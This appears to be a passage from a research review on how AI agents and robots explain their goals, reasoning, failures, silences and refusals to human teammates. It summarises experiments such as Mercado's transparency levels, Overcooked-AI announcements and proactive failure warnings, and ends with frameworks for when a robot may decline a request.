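The questions in the viewing experiment covered perceiving the situation, understanding it and predicting what would happen next. Researchers who design displays for operators of unmanned vehicles divide what an agent should reveal about itself in a similar way. The examples are illustrations for the delivery drone.

| Level | What the agent reveals | Example |
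|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state and goals | "I am flying to the drop-off by the long route." |
| 2 | Its reasoning | "I consider flying over the water dangerous." |
| 3 | The outcome it projects, and how uncertain it is | "I expect to arrive in 12 minutes, give or take two." |

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested these levels with people who directed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a plan and offered an alternative. Participants had to accept the recommendation when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Each participant used three displays, which showed level 1, levels 1 and 2, and all three levels, respectively.

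The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research for military use, quotes the effects on accuracy:

| Change to the display | Correct use of the agent's advice | Correct rejection of its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Adding reasoning to level 1 | 11% higher | 12% higher |
| Adding level 3 to levels 1 and 2 | 2% higher | 14% higher |

The agent's reasoning helped people use good advice and reject bad advice. Level 3 helped mainly with rejecting bad advice, and Mercado and colleagues do not count the 2% as an increase. Trust rose with transparency, but perceived workload did not. The increase in trust is encouraging because people also became better at recognising when the agent was wrong.

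This is stronger evidence for explanations than the BW4T result, but for a different kind of teamwork. The participants' job was to judge the agent's plans, so an explanation of a plan was directly relevant to their decision. In BW4T, the explanation was about the partner's work, and people had to read it while doing their own. Because level 3 covers both projected outcomes and uncertainty, the 14% improvement could also have come mainly from the information about uncertainty.

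Other studies of displays for unmanned vehicles only partly agree. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, also found that transparency need not increase workload, but showing uncertainty did not raise trust any further. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), people seemed to find a similar interface less usable when it showed uncertainty, yet they performed better. Ratings can therefore mislead in both directions, and a designer who relied on them here would have removed information that helped.

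*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, finds indications that people perform better when a system presents a proposal together with its reasons. It suggests that a well-designed display should add little workload, although the effects vary with the task and the type of agent. The National Academies committee argues, however, that people generally can't absorb extensive explanations when their workload is high. In fast-moving work, it expects them to rely on a display of what the system is doing, and to use explanations mainly to understand the system better next time.

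### A robot that gives a reason or an order

An agent could tell its teammate what to do instead of giving a reason. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) compared the two approaches in a task where a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces either the door or the room. Facing the door is better because the robot's sensors can then see the exit.

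The 151 participants took part online, clicking buttons to choose which way to turn the table and then watching videos of the result. The researchers tempted them towards the worse option by telling them that the table was already turned slightly that way. If the person and the robot tried to turn the table in opposite directions, it did not move.

People in a pilot study had lost trust in a robot that never gave way, so Nikolaidis and colleagues had their robot decide how long to insist. It estimated how likely each person was to change direction after a disagreement and, in one version, after a command. It updated these estimates as it observed the person's choices.

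The planner valued the better position at 20 and the worse one at 15, and each lost step reduced the value of a later success by 10%. After two lost steps, the better position is still worth 20 × 0.9² = 16.2, more than the 15 for giving in at once. After three, it is worth only 14.6. Holding out briefly is therefore worthwhile only against someone who is likely to change their mind.

Each participant worked with one of three versions of the robot:

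| What the robot could say | Participants who switched to the better position |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

The command worked significantly better than either silence or the statement about the robot's internal state, which did not differ significantly from each other. Trust in the commanding robot was within half a point of trust in the silent one on a five-point scale. Nikolaidis and colleagues could not establish the same for the robot that talked about its internal state. They conclude that it did not retain people's trust, but failing to show that two ratings are equivalent does not show that they differ.

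The participants' comments are better evidence of a problem. One wrote that the robot "thinks that he knows better than me". In a follow-up with 52 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues dropped the words "I think" to make the robot sound more assertive. 90% switched, which was not significantly more than 79%. Trust was similar, and several people still didn't believe the robot.

Nikolaidis and colleagues describe the contrast as telling people *how* to do the task or *why* the robot acts as it does. But "I know the best way" is a poor example of a why, because it expresses confidence without giving the actual reason, which is that the robot cannot see the exit when it faces the room. They suggest trying an explanation like this in future. Their experiment shows that a clear command can work better than an unsupported claim to know best, but not that it works better than a good reason.

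They also point out that the participants could not check the robot's claim. They contrast this with a driving study by Koo and colleagues, in which messages such as "There is an obstacle ahead", which a driver can check by looking at the road, improved driving, while messages about what the car was doing made it worse.

The 100% result is good only because the robot was right. If the robot had preferred the worse position, the same obedience would have led every pair to a worse result. If it had given a reason, people would at least have had something to object to. The percentages compare whole strategies rather than individual messages, because some people changed direction after the first disagreement and never heard the robot speak.

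### A cook that announces its next task

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) paired people with an Overcooked-AI agent that announced its decisions as it made them. A person in this game has to anticipate a series of small decisions by a partner moving around the same kitchen, whereas the robot's partner had only two positions to choose between.

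The agent has two learned parts. A "Manager" chooses one of twelve subtasks, such as fetching an onion or serving soup, and a "Worker" then chooses the individual movements for that subtask. When the agent announces its subtask, it therefore gives the actual reason for its movements. The announcement explains why the agent is walking towards the onions, but not why it is fetching an onion instead of a dish.

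Fernandes and Sardinha first tried displaying every choice. Eight pilot testers found this overwhelming, because the Manager often changed its choice even when the agent was working steadily on one thing. They therefore limited the messages to four situations:

| Situation | Form of the message |
|---|---|
| The person is in or next to the agent's path | "Excuse me, I want to …" |
| The subtask is essential for progress, such as adding the last onion | "I'll …" |
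| The agent has walked a set distance since its last message | "I'm going to …" |
| The Manager has switched to a new subtask | "Now I'll …" |

The system filled in the subtask and waited at least six seconds before sending another message. Some players saw the message as text at the bottom of the screen for four seconds, while others heard a computer voice read the same words. Thirty-eight people each played four 80-second games.

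| | No messages (14 people) | Text (14 people) | Speech (10 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Improvement per game | 4.6 points | 8.0 points | 11.2 points |
| Bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

The messages did not significantly change the scores. The 95% interval implied by the reported test runs from 25 points worse with messages to about 4 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely. Text and speech produced similar scores and similar workload ratings.

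Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that the messages may have helped people adapt to the agent faster, though the difference in improvement was not significant either (p = 0.087). Linear fits to the reported scores rise from about 118 points in the first game to 132 in the fourth for the silent group, from 99 to 133 for the speech group, and from 101 to 125 for the text group. The groups that received messages therefore started behind the silent group and roughly caught up, but hardly overtook it. The messages may instead have distracted people at first, or the weaker players may have landed in those groups by chance.

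The effect on the bond is clearer. Players who heard the agent felt a significantly weaker bond with it than players in either of the other groups, and the overall difference remained significant after correcting for the 13 scales tested. Text made no significant difference compared with silence, but it may still weaken the bond, because several people in that group did not notice the messages until the later games.

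### Why the announcements went out of date

Fernandes and Sardinha attribute the weaker bond to how the agent makes decisions. At every time step, the Manager chooses a subtask based only on what it observes at that moment, without a stored plan. When the agent announces that it will fetch an onion, that is its current choice, but it may choose differently a moment later.

Even a small chance of switching at each step can quickly make announcements out of date. The games ran at ten frames per second. If the Manager chose once per frame and had a 2% chance of abandoning its subtask each time, the probability that it would keep the subtask for three seconds would be 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55. Nearly half of its announcements would then be out of date within three seconds. The system also waits at least six seconds between messages, so it can't announce a change that comes straight after another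 message.

The agent therefore makes momentary choices but has no intentions, unlike the BW4T agent of Harbers and colleagues. That agent adopts the goal of delivering a particular block and drops that goal only if something changes, for example if the team no longer needs the block. Its announcements can turn out to be wrong too, but only when it learns something new.

One player who read the agent's messages complained that it would announce one task and then do another, and learned to watch its actions instead. A player in the speech group had expected to become more synchronised with the agent but felt increasingly blocked by it. A partner of the silent agent wrote, "I think we became friends," although that agent switched subtasks in the same way, without telling anyone what to expect.

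This account fits the comments, but Fernandes and Sardinha did not test it directly, because they did not compare the agent with one that keeps to its subtasks. The speech group was also small, and the quality of the computer voice varied between browsers, so an irritating voice could have had the same effect. An experiment that used the same voice for a committed and an uncommitted agent would separate these possibilities.

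Fernandes and Sardinha propose making the Manager commit to a subtask for longer than one step. That would make the announcements more reliable, though it could make the agent slower to react when the kitchen changes. They also suggest giving the agent a model of its human partner. Several players wanted the agent to do more than announce what it was doing. One thought that when a player was in the way, the agent should tell them to move instead of saying that it was trying to serve a plate.

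Another way to tell people what an agent will do next is to train a separate program to predict it. Fernandes and Sardinha describe such a system by Wang, Chen and Liu (2024), also for Overcooked-AI. The program learned from records of an agent's past games and showed the human player the agent's predicted next actions. According to Fernandes and Sardinha, this improved coordination even though nobody could interpret the agent itself. The display gives no reason for the actions, so it is closer to a status report about the near future than to an explanation. But it forecasts where the other cook is about to go, which the spoken subtasks could not do reliably. The program needs separate training on a large collection of recorded games.

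### When explanations change performance

| Study | What people learned | Joint performance | How people felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbers and colleagues | Goals they could usually infer | No clear change | Better idea of what the agent was doing |
| Paleja and colleagues, novices | The current action, or the full decision tree | Faster with the action, no benefit from the tree | Better teammate with the tree |
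| Paleja and colleagues, experts | The same | Slower | Better teammate with the tree |
| Mercado and colleagues | Reasons and uncertainty behind a plan they had to judge | More accurate decisions | More trust |
| Nikolaidis and colleagues | That the robot thought it knew best | No clear change | Some disbelief |
| Fernandes and Sardinha | A subtask that might soon change | No clear change | Weaker bond with speech |

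Information about an agent seems to improve performance when people don't already have it and are about to make a decision that depends on it. The operators in Mercado's study had to accept or reject a plan, and they could not see the agent's reasoning without the display. A novice in Minecraft who reads that the partner is chopping birch can gather something else. The commands in the table-carrying task also fit this pattern, because people learned from them which way to turn. In BW4T, by contrast, the goals mostly confirmed what people could already infer.

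The novices benefited from a bare statement of their partner's action but not from the tree that explained it, so the benefit of an explaining agent can't be assumed to come from the reasons it gives. Mercado's is the only one of these studies in which reasons clearly improved performance, and there the person's main task was to judge the agent's reasoning. The treasure hunters described earlier, who found more treasure when drones justified a new path by its expected results, were also deciding whether to take advice.

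Three other explanations could account for the many null results. One is that the experiments were too small. This is a serious concern for the BW4T study, whose margin of error was more than a minute. It is less convincing for Overcooked-AI, where the scores leave little room for a benefit. It also can't explain why Minecraft experts got significantly slower, unless that result is a fluke of a small sample.

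The ease of the tasks better accounts for the results in BW4T and possibly in Overcooked-AI. The people in the Overcooked-AI study rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average and could see the whole kitchen, so they may have worked out a good routine without help. But an easy task should only make an explanation useless, so it doesn't account for why experts with a redundant explanation did worse than experts with none.

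This may be because an expert gains less from an explanation but still has to spend time looking at it, the same kind of trade-off as in STEAM's rule for when a message is worth sending. The main problem with this account is that neither Paleja's nor Fernandes and Sardinha's participants reported a higher workload with explanations. People might not notice a series of brief glances at a display, so eye tracking or a record of pauses would be a better test than a questionnaire.

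These accounts also lead to different predictions. If stated goals did not help because the tasks were easy, they should help when a partner's motives are hard to guess, as with the colour-blind partner that Harbers and colleagues proposed. If the problem is attention, experts should do better when they study the decision tree between games than when they read it while building.

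## Studies of how people rate unprompted, requested and late explanations

If explanations slow experts down by distracting them, the timing of an explanation may matter as much as its content. An agent can explain itself before it acts, after something has gone wrong, or only when a teammate asks. Most researchers who have compared these options asked people to rate the agent, and few measured how well the team worked.

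### What a rating can show

A rating records what someone thinks of an agent, such as whether they trust it or whether its message came at a good time. These opinions matter because people may switch off an agent that annoys them, however useful it is.

Ratings can't show whether two teammates coordinated. In several of the joint tasks described earlier, people's opinions changed while performance did not. Many rating studies also have people watch videos, so the raters have no work of their own to fit around the robot's.

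Ratings can miss changes in people's attitudes. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) gave participants a second task while they supervised a robot, and used their behaviour to measure trust. Explanations affected this behaviour at first, but the effect faded over repeated trials. The participants' survey answers did not reflect these changes in trust.

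### A robot that warns before it fails

In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied a robot that helps a worker assemble gearbox kits. It has to pick a screw from a bin and place it in a tray called a caddy. The researchers staged three failures: the bin was empty, someone moved the bin while the robot was looking for screws, or the caddy was out of reach.

The robot runs on a behaviour tree, a plan that divides a task into subgoals and actions. A plain behaviour tree can identify which action failed but not why. LeMasurier and colleagues therefore added "assumption checkers", which monitor the conditions that each action depends on. In the part of the tree that detects screws, they work as follows:

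1. One checker continuously confirms that the camera image is up to date.
2. Others test conditions before or after particular actions.
3. If an assumption or an action fails, the robot tries that part of the tree again, up to three times.
4. If the problem remains, the robot reports the failed assumption and the subgoal it can no longer achieve, without attempting the action that would probably fail.

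The researchers placed the checkers by hand, so the robot can warn only about problems that its designers anticipated.

They compared three versions of the robot. The proactive example below is an illustration, while the other two follow the paper's wording.

| Version | When it reports | Template | Message for an empty bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | After the failure | "I could not complete my task." | The same |
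| Reactive | After the failure | "I could not [subgoal] because I was not able to [action]." | "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw." |
| Proactive | When an assumption fails | "[Failed assumption] so I will not be able to [subgoal]." | "There are no screws in the bin so I will not be able to pick screw." |

Nobody asks the robot anything in any version. The "reactive" message is therefore a late explanation, not an answer to a question.

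The 186 participants each watched three videos online, each showing a different version and a different type of failure. They rated the robot from 1 to 7 and chose the cause of the failure from a list.

| | Base | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence | 3.57 | 4.12 | 4.55 |
| Trust | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| The explanation helped me understand the failure | 2.41 | 4.85 | 5.91 |
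| The robot explained at an appropriate time | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 |
| The robot should have explained sooner | 4.71 | 4.91 | 3.74 |
| Correct cause, empty bin | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Correct cause, moved bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Correct cause, caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The proactive version did significantly better than the reactive one on every measure, and 127 participants preferred it, while 49 preferred the reactive version and 7 the base version. Scores on the questions about the cause are the strongest evidence of understanding because those questions have a right answer.

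### Earlier or better informed

The proactive message came earlier than the reactive one, but it also gave the cause of the failure, which the reactive one left out. Viewers who heard that the caddy was too far away only had to pick that answer from the list. These results therefore don't show that people understood more because the robot explained itself earlier.

The wrong answers suggest that the message's content mattered a great deal. When the bin was empty, 52% of those who heard the reactive message thought the robot had missed screws that were there. This is a natural reading of "I was not able to detect screw". A late message saying that the bin was empty would presumably have prevented this mistake just as well as an early one.

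A message's content also affected how people judged its timing. The base and reactive versions reported the failure at the same moment, but people rated the reactive version's timing as significantly more appropriate, by 0.59 points. One participant complained that the base robot stood still for quite a while and then gave no explanation. LeMasurier and colleagues suggest that people expect a less detailed message to arrive sooner. The proactive version scored 1.17 points higher than the reactive one, and some of that gap may reflect its more informative message.

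The other timing question, whether the robot should have explained sooner, is better evidence that people noticed the earlier warning. Answers did not differ significantly between the base and reactive versions, so content seems to have had little influence on them. The proactive version scored 1.17 points lower than the reactive one, meaning fewer people wanted an earlier explanation.

Two more versions would separate timing from content. One would name the cause after the failure, as in "I could not pick the screw because the bin is empty." The other would give an early warning without a cause, as in "I will not be able to pick the screw."

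The main practical advantage of an early warning is that a co-worker can act on it, for example by refilling an empty bin. Testing this would need a different experiment, because the participants watched videos and could not intervene. Reporting a problem immediately may be a mistake if the robot could solve it alone. One participant noticed a delay in the proactive version and thought it reasonable for the robot to try to fix the problem before reporting it.

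### A robot behind the player's back

In *Effects of Proactive Explanations by Autonomous Systems on Human-Robot Trust* (Zhu, 2020), participants worked with a real robot. Each participant moved around a board on a computer screen, spending resources of four colours and solving a simple sum after each move. Behind them, the robot "collected" one colour at a time by turning to face a coloured block. Participants could see on the screen roughly how much of each colour they had, but had to turn around to see which one the robot was collecting.

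The robot regularly switched to collecting the colour with the smallest supply relative to the amount needed. In one version, it switched without saying anything. In another, it announced the change by saying, for example, "I am going to collect red resources." In the third, it added that the player was low on red and seemed likely to need a lot of it. Zhu calls both kinds of announcement proactive explanations, but the shorter one is a status report because it gives no reason for the switch.

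Each participant played with all three versions, and 21 of the 32 sessions produced usable data. Participants rated their trust before the first game and after each game.

| | Trust (0 to 10) | Time spent watching the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 7.08 | – |
| No announcement | 6.68 | 4.2% |
| Announcement | 7.52 | 3.3% |
| Announcement with a reason | 7.84 | 2.5% |

Zhu compared the versions using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The trust ratings were about 8 times more likely if the plain announcement made a difference than if it did not. For the announcement with a reason, the Bayes factor was about 42. But it was only 1.3 for the difference between the two announcements, which is practically no evidence either way. Some participants found the reasons wordy and unnecessary. Zhu and Williams (2020) also report a positive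 relationship between proactive explanations and trust.

The trust questionnaire may have favoured a robot that talks. Three of its 14 items are about how often the robot will provide feedback, provide appropriate information and communicate with people. The plain announcement raised the average by 0.84 points, or about 11.8 points across all 14 items. An increase of about 4 points on each of those three items would account for the whole difference, even if people found the robot no more reliable.

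The time participants spent watching the robot is more relevant to teamwork, because turning around takes attention away from the game. Participants told Zhu that they checked more often when the robot was silent because they had no other way of knowing what it was doing. The watching times come from only 17 recordings. The data favoured a difference between silence and an announcement with a reason (a Bayes factor of about 23), but the analysis of all three versions together was inconclusive (about 1.1). Zhu did not report whether less checking led to better play.

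### Explaining unasked or only on request

Neither of these experiments let people ask the robot for a reason. Few studies directly compare unprompted explanations with explanations on request. The clearest is *Towards Human–Robot Teaming* (Chiou, Demir and colleagues, 2021), which also measured performance.

In this study, a robot searched a partly collapsed building in Minecraft while a participant followed its video feed and marked victims, blocked passages and new openings on a map. A researcher secretly controlled the robot using scripted messages. In each of two missions, four blocked passages and four unexpected openings gave the robot reasons to depart from its planned route. All the robots sent status reports, such as which room was next, but they differed in how they handled explanations:

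- **Always explain:** the robot explained each departure from the plan unasked and also answered questions.
- **Explain if asked:** the robot gave reasons only in answer to questions.
- **Primed to ask:** the robot did the same, but participants had practised starting the conversation with a question during training.
- **Never explain:** the robot apologised that it was unable to help if someone asked for a reason.

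Chiou and colleagues added the priming because most people in pilot tests did not ask the robot for information. This is a practical reason not to rely on people asking questions. Asking also takes effort. Chiou and colleagues count five steps: working out what one needs to know, forming the question, sending it, watching for the answer and processing it. A person who receives an unprompted explanation only has to watch for messages and process them.

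Despite this, explaining unasked had no clear advantage. The four groups, of 15 people each, did not differ significantly in the percentage of victims they marked correctly or in how much they trusted the robot. Participants whose robot always explained drew more accurate maps than those primed to ask (p = 0.020), but the overall test for map accuracy was not significant. Four groups allow six pairwise comparisons, so a single result like this may well be due to chance.

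Random assignment also left the groups with unequal Minecraft experience. On a scale from 0 to 7, people in the "explain if asked" group rated their experience at 5.7 on average, compared with 3.3 for those whose robot always explained. If experience helped with the task, this imbalance could have hidden a benefit of unprompted explanation.

Chiou and colleagues also analysed the messages across all the teams. Teams did best with a moderate number of explanations and a robot that volunteered information. But the researchers counted a message as an explanation only if it followed a question such as "Why did you skip E0?" They counted unprompted reasons as volunteered information, together with status reports such as "All clear", so the analysis can't show whether the teams benefited from unprompted reasons or just from status reports.

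### How much a team wants to know

Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that proactive messages from a simulated AI teammate helped when a team was starting to coordinate, but teams whose AI teammate was not proactive improved more. This suggests that an agent should send fewer unprompted messages once the team has settled into a pattern, when they can become distracting. The study covered proactive communication in general, so it does not show that the teams received too many explanations.

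Hauptman and colleagues (2024) varied how much an AI teammate explained, and participants rated the agent that explained less as more trustworthy and more competent. The ratings alone don't show why. People may have taken frequent explanations as a sign that the agent was unsure of itself, or they may not have needed the information. In separate design sessions, participants thought that what an agent explains, and when, should depend on what the team needs to know.

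People in design sessions also find it easier to judge an agent they have already used. Jain, Farzan and Lee (2023), in *Co-Designing with Users the Explanations for a Proactive Auto-Response Messaging Agent*, had 14 people use an agent for two weeks before discussing it in pairs. The agent replied to incoming messages when it predicted that its user was unavailable, and told the sender something about why. Participants formed theories about how it worked, and wanted explanations when its behaviour did not fit those theories. This supports explaining behaviour that people don't expect, which is also the idea behind the surprise triggers described earlier.

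Participants reacted more emotionally to some of the agent's actions because it acted between two people, and a wrong or awkward reply could affect a friendship. Users knew why they were unavailable, while the agent could only guess, so Jain and colleagues see explanations partly as a chance for users to correct the agent. A short reason can be enough if it reveals a mistaken belief.

### Explaining why an agent stayed silent

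An agent that speaks only when necessary leaves its teammate to interpret its silence. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* describes SpotMe, an assistant that helps people explore a public data dashboard about fatal police use of force in the United States. SpotMe makes some of its silent decisions visible.

About every 15 seconds, SpotMe reviews the last 30 seconds of screenshots, speech, and mouse and keyboard activity. A language model then decides whether to stay silent, ask if the user wants help, or help immediately, based on the strength of the evidence, the likely benefit of helping, and the drawbacks of staying silent and of interrupting. STEAM also weighs a message's benefit against its drawbacks, but SpotMe makes a new judgement each time instead of using values for the drawbacks fixed by its designers.

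SpotMe's Audit panel shows what the system perceived, how it interpreted the situation, what help it considered, and why it spoke or stayed silent. In one scenario, a user says he is interested in a county because he has heard rumours about it. SpotMe identifies a reason to suggest interpreting the data cautiously, but the user has switched off that kind of help, so it stays silent and records why.

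Sixteen people took part in sessions of about 90 minutes. They first used SpotMe without looking at the Audit, then reviewed its decisions, and finally adjusted its settings. Before seeing the Audit, three had taken SpotMe's silence for a delay or assumed it was waiting for them to ask something. Afterwards, they described the silence as a deliberate choice. All 16 agreed that seeing the silent decisions helped them understand how SpotMe decided whether to act, giving an average rating of 6.4 out of 7.

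Participants who understood why SpotMe had stayed silent did not always accept its decision. One person had wanted confirmation that she had completed a step but, after reading the reason, was glad that SpotMe had left her to work it out. Another understood a similar reason and still wanted the confirmation. A third wanted to tell SpotMe not to stay silent the next time. Five participants could see what SpotMe had observed but wondered how it drew conclusions about them from this, such as how mouse movements could show that someone was confused.

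The study had no comparison group and everyone saw the Audit at the same stage, so it can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of spending more time with SpotMe. The ratings also measure only how well people felt they understood SpotMe. A stronger test would ask people with and without the Audit to predict when SpotMe would stay silent. SpotMe's users were exploring data for themselves, and a teammate who depends on the agent's work might interpret its silence differently.

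Participants also wanted control over when SpotMe could interrupt. Seven chose to let it help directly, four wanted it to ask first, two wanted it to stay silent, and three said it depended on the situation. Of the nine who let it keep watching their screen, speech and mouse activity, four still restricted it to asking or staying silent. One participant felt more comfortable with the "ask first" setting because she could look up what SpotMe had considered but not offered. Control may matter more for trust than explanation does. *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2025) found that people trusted a robot more when they had more control during conflicts, while its explanations made no significant difference.

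An agent that announced every decision to stay silent would interrupt people anyway. At one decision every 15 seconds, SpotMe would make 240 in an hour. It therefore leaves out repeated decisions about an unchanged situation and puts the rest in a record that people can open when they like. This avoids interruptions but has the main weakness of explanations on request, which is that a user who doesn't suspect a problem has little reason to look. A delivery drone could reduce this risk by sending its operator an occasional "nothing has changed" message and keeping its detailed reasons in a log.

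In *ProACT*, an agent identifies a problem in a group conversation before it speaks, but the group sees neither this diagnosis nor a reason for the agent's silence. The evaluation uses 3,244 examples, half of which call for silence. Another language model acts as the judge and checks, among other things, that the agent's messages contain no unnecessary explanation. The evaluation can test whether the agent's decisions match the benchmark's labels, but not whether people would understand why it stayed silent.

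### Separating timing, content and amount

Earlier explanations often also differ in content or come in addition to other messages. The table shows what changed in the main comparisons. The last row refers to the treasure hunt described earlier.

| Comparison | Timing | Content | Number of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeMasurier and colleagues: proactive or reactive | Changed | Changed | Same |
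| LeMasurier and colleagues: reactive or base | Same | Changed | Same |
| Zhu: announcement with or without a reason | Same | Changed | Same |
| Chiou and colleagues: always explain or explain if asked | Changed | Similar | Changed |
| Luebbers and colleagues: fixed intervals or value above cost | Changed | Similar | Same |

The effect of content is the easiest to identify. Adding even a shallow reason to a late failure message improved people's ratings of the robot, but adding a reason to an announcement made no clear difference in Zhu's smaller study, perhaps because people want a reason more when something has gone wrong than when the robot is simply switching colours.

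Only the treasure hunt study comes close to isolating the effect of timing, but its result is based on ratings from a few spectators. Hauptman's experiment is more relevant to the amount of explanation, but amount and content are hard to separate because an agent that explains less also leaves out particular information.

Researchers could test whether it matters who starts the exchange by pairing participants in a task like the search of the collapsed building. One participant in each pair would receive explanations only by asking, while the other would receive the same explanations at the same points in the mission without asking. A difference in performance would show whether the effort of asking outweighs the advantage of choosing what to hear.

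## Refusing a teammate's request and explaining why

In this section, a refusal means declining, dropping or altering a goal that a teammate has requested. A reason given with the refusal is a proactive explanation, because the teammate asked only for an action. The agent does not have to find the right moment to speak, since the teammate is already waiting for an answer. It only has to decide how much of its reasoning to include.

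Explaining a refusal also places fairly little burden on the teammate. Mirsky's *Bad AI, Good AI* describes an experiment in which people found a robot significantly less helpful when it interrupted them, even when the team performed no worse. The teammate already expects a reply to the request, so a few extra words do not add an interruption.

### What an unexplained refusal leaves open

Caponetto (2023), in *The pragmatic structure of refusal*, groups refusing, rejecting and declining as "negative second-turn" speech acts, since each responds to something another speaker has said. By the time one teammate refuses another's request, the requester may already expect the other to agree. A refusal upsets that expectation and leaves the task undone, so the requester has to find another way to do it or give it up. An agent that abandons a joint goal has a duty to tell its teammates, but this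 duty does not apply to an agent that refuses at the outset, because it never shared the goal.

Dannenhauer and colleagues argue that an agent that can reject or change its goals is less predictable to its teammates and should therefore be able to explain itself. An operator who knows that a drone sometimes changes its goals is more likely to suspect a change whenever the drone does something odd, even if it has not refused a request.

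They list six reasons an agent may have for refusing. The last column of the table is an illustration.

| Reason | Example | What the requester could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Differing information | A robot helping to carry a box sees a dangerous obstacle behind the person | Step around the obstacle and carry on |
| Too many goals | A teammate wants help from an agent that is busy with the supervisor's task | Wait, ask someone else, or ask the supervisor to change the priorities |
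| Ethical conflict | Someone tells an agent to harm a person | Drop the request |
| Impasse | The agent's battery is too low, or something blocks its way | Recharge it, clear the way, or send another agent |
| Task violation | The delivery address is outside the permitted area | Change the address, or ask for an exception |
| Safety | A drone could arrive on time only by flying too fast to avoid obstacles | Allow more time |

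A requester who doesn't know why a teammate refused may choose the wrong response. Asking again in ten minutes may work if the agent was busy, but an agent that objects to harming someone will refuse again. In the box example, the reason matters more than the refusal, because the person needs to know about the obstacle in any case.

The categories overlap. Aha and Coman (2017), in *The AI Rebellion*, argue that refusals of every type usually arise because teammates have different information. They include information that only the agent has, such as its own motivation and its memory of its teammates' strengths and needs. The busy agent is also an example, since its teammate may not know about its orders. If they are right, a reason will often supply the fact that the requester was missing. But two teammates can agree on all the facts and still rank their goals differently. A reason then shows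 them where they disagree but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

### One refusal in three versions

In the example of too many goals, a supervisor has told a surveillance agent to map an area and take pictures and video. Other team members have to clear a path, and one asks the agent to help move an obstacle. Dannenhauer and colleagues do not write out the agent's reply, so the three replies below are illustrations, which assume it is 10:30.

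| Reply | What the requester can predict | What the requester can do |
|---|---|---|
| "No." | The agent will not help now | Ask again, try other agents, or give up |
| "No, I am mapping for the supervisor." | The agent will carry on mapping and probably refuse similar requests until it finishes | Look for another helper, or ask the supervisor to release the agent |
| "No, I am mapping until 10:40; ask agent C." | The agent expects to finish mapping in ten minutes | Ask C now, or come back at 10:40 |

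After a bare "no", the requester can't tell whether the agent is busy or has noticed that the obstacle is dangerous to move. If it is dangerous, finding another helper would be a mistake. Either reply that mentions mapping makes danger a much less likely reason for the refusal.

Aha and Coman borrow the term "positive no" from Ury's advice on how people should refuse. It means a refusal that supports something rather than merely opposing the request. "I am mapping for the supervisor" is a positive no because it states the goal the agent is protecting. The requester also learns who could change the agent's priorities, which the reply that recommends C leaves out.

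That reply saves more time if nobody wants to involve the supervisor. Suppose four other agents are nearby, only C is free, and each takes a minute to answer. A requester who tries them in random order needs 2.5 requests on average to reach C, so knowing whom to ask saves a minute and a half on average. However, "ask agent C" is a suggestion rather than a reason, "until 10:40" is partly a forecast, and either can be wrong. The mapping may overrun, or C may have taken on another job since the surveillance agent last heard from it.

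A human requester who is told about the supervisor can infer that an appeal is possible, but a software requester would need a rule to do so. Software can easily use a time and the name of another agent, though, if the message has fields for them.

### Five conditions for accepting a request

To give the right reason, an agent has to know which consideration led it to refuse. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions that a robot should check before accepting an instruction. The surveillance agent could refuse based on any of them.

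| Condition | Question for the robot | Possible refusal by the surveillance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Do I know how to do it? | "I do not know how to move an obstacle." |
| Capacity | Am I physically able to do it? | "It is too heavy for me." |
| Goal priority and timing | Can I do it right now? | "I am mapping until 10:40." |
| Social role and obligation | Does my role oblige me to do it? | "I take instructions only from the supervisor." |
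| Normative permissibility | Does it violate a principle? | "Moving it could injure someone." |

Whether an agent attributes its refusal to timing or to obligation affects what happens later. If it says it is busy until 10:40 when the real problem is that it takes instructions only from the supervisor, the requester will come back at 10:40 and hear another refusal. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues illustrate how a robot can go wrong if it ignores roles and permissions. It might follow a stranger down the street when told "Please follow me," or tear a plank off the neighbour's fence when a contractor asks for one more for the floor.

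Briggs and Scheutz built a simple version of these checks into a robot's language system. The system proceeds as follows:

1. It works out whether the speaker wants the robot to do something. An indirect request such as "Could you deliver the package?" counts.
2. It checks whether the robot knows how. If not, the robot says, "Sorry, I do not know how to do that."
3. It checks whether the robot should adopt the goal. If not, it looks up the facts responsible and turns them into a reason.
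4. It submits the goal for execution and watches for failure. If there is a recorded cause, the robot states it. Otherwise it says only, "Sorry, I cannot do that."

If nothing fails, the robot says "Okay." The rule behind the third step is:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Here α is the robot and φ is what the speaker wants. The robot adopts the goal if it has an obligation to achieve φ and no permission to leave φ undone. An obligation comes from a role, for example when the speaker is the robot's superior. Permission comes from a safety rule that lets any agent leave φ undone if φ could harm an agent, including the robot.

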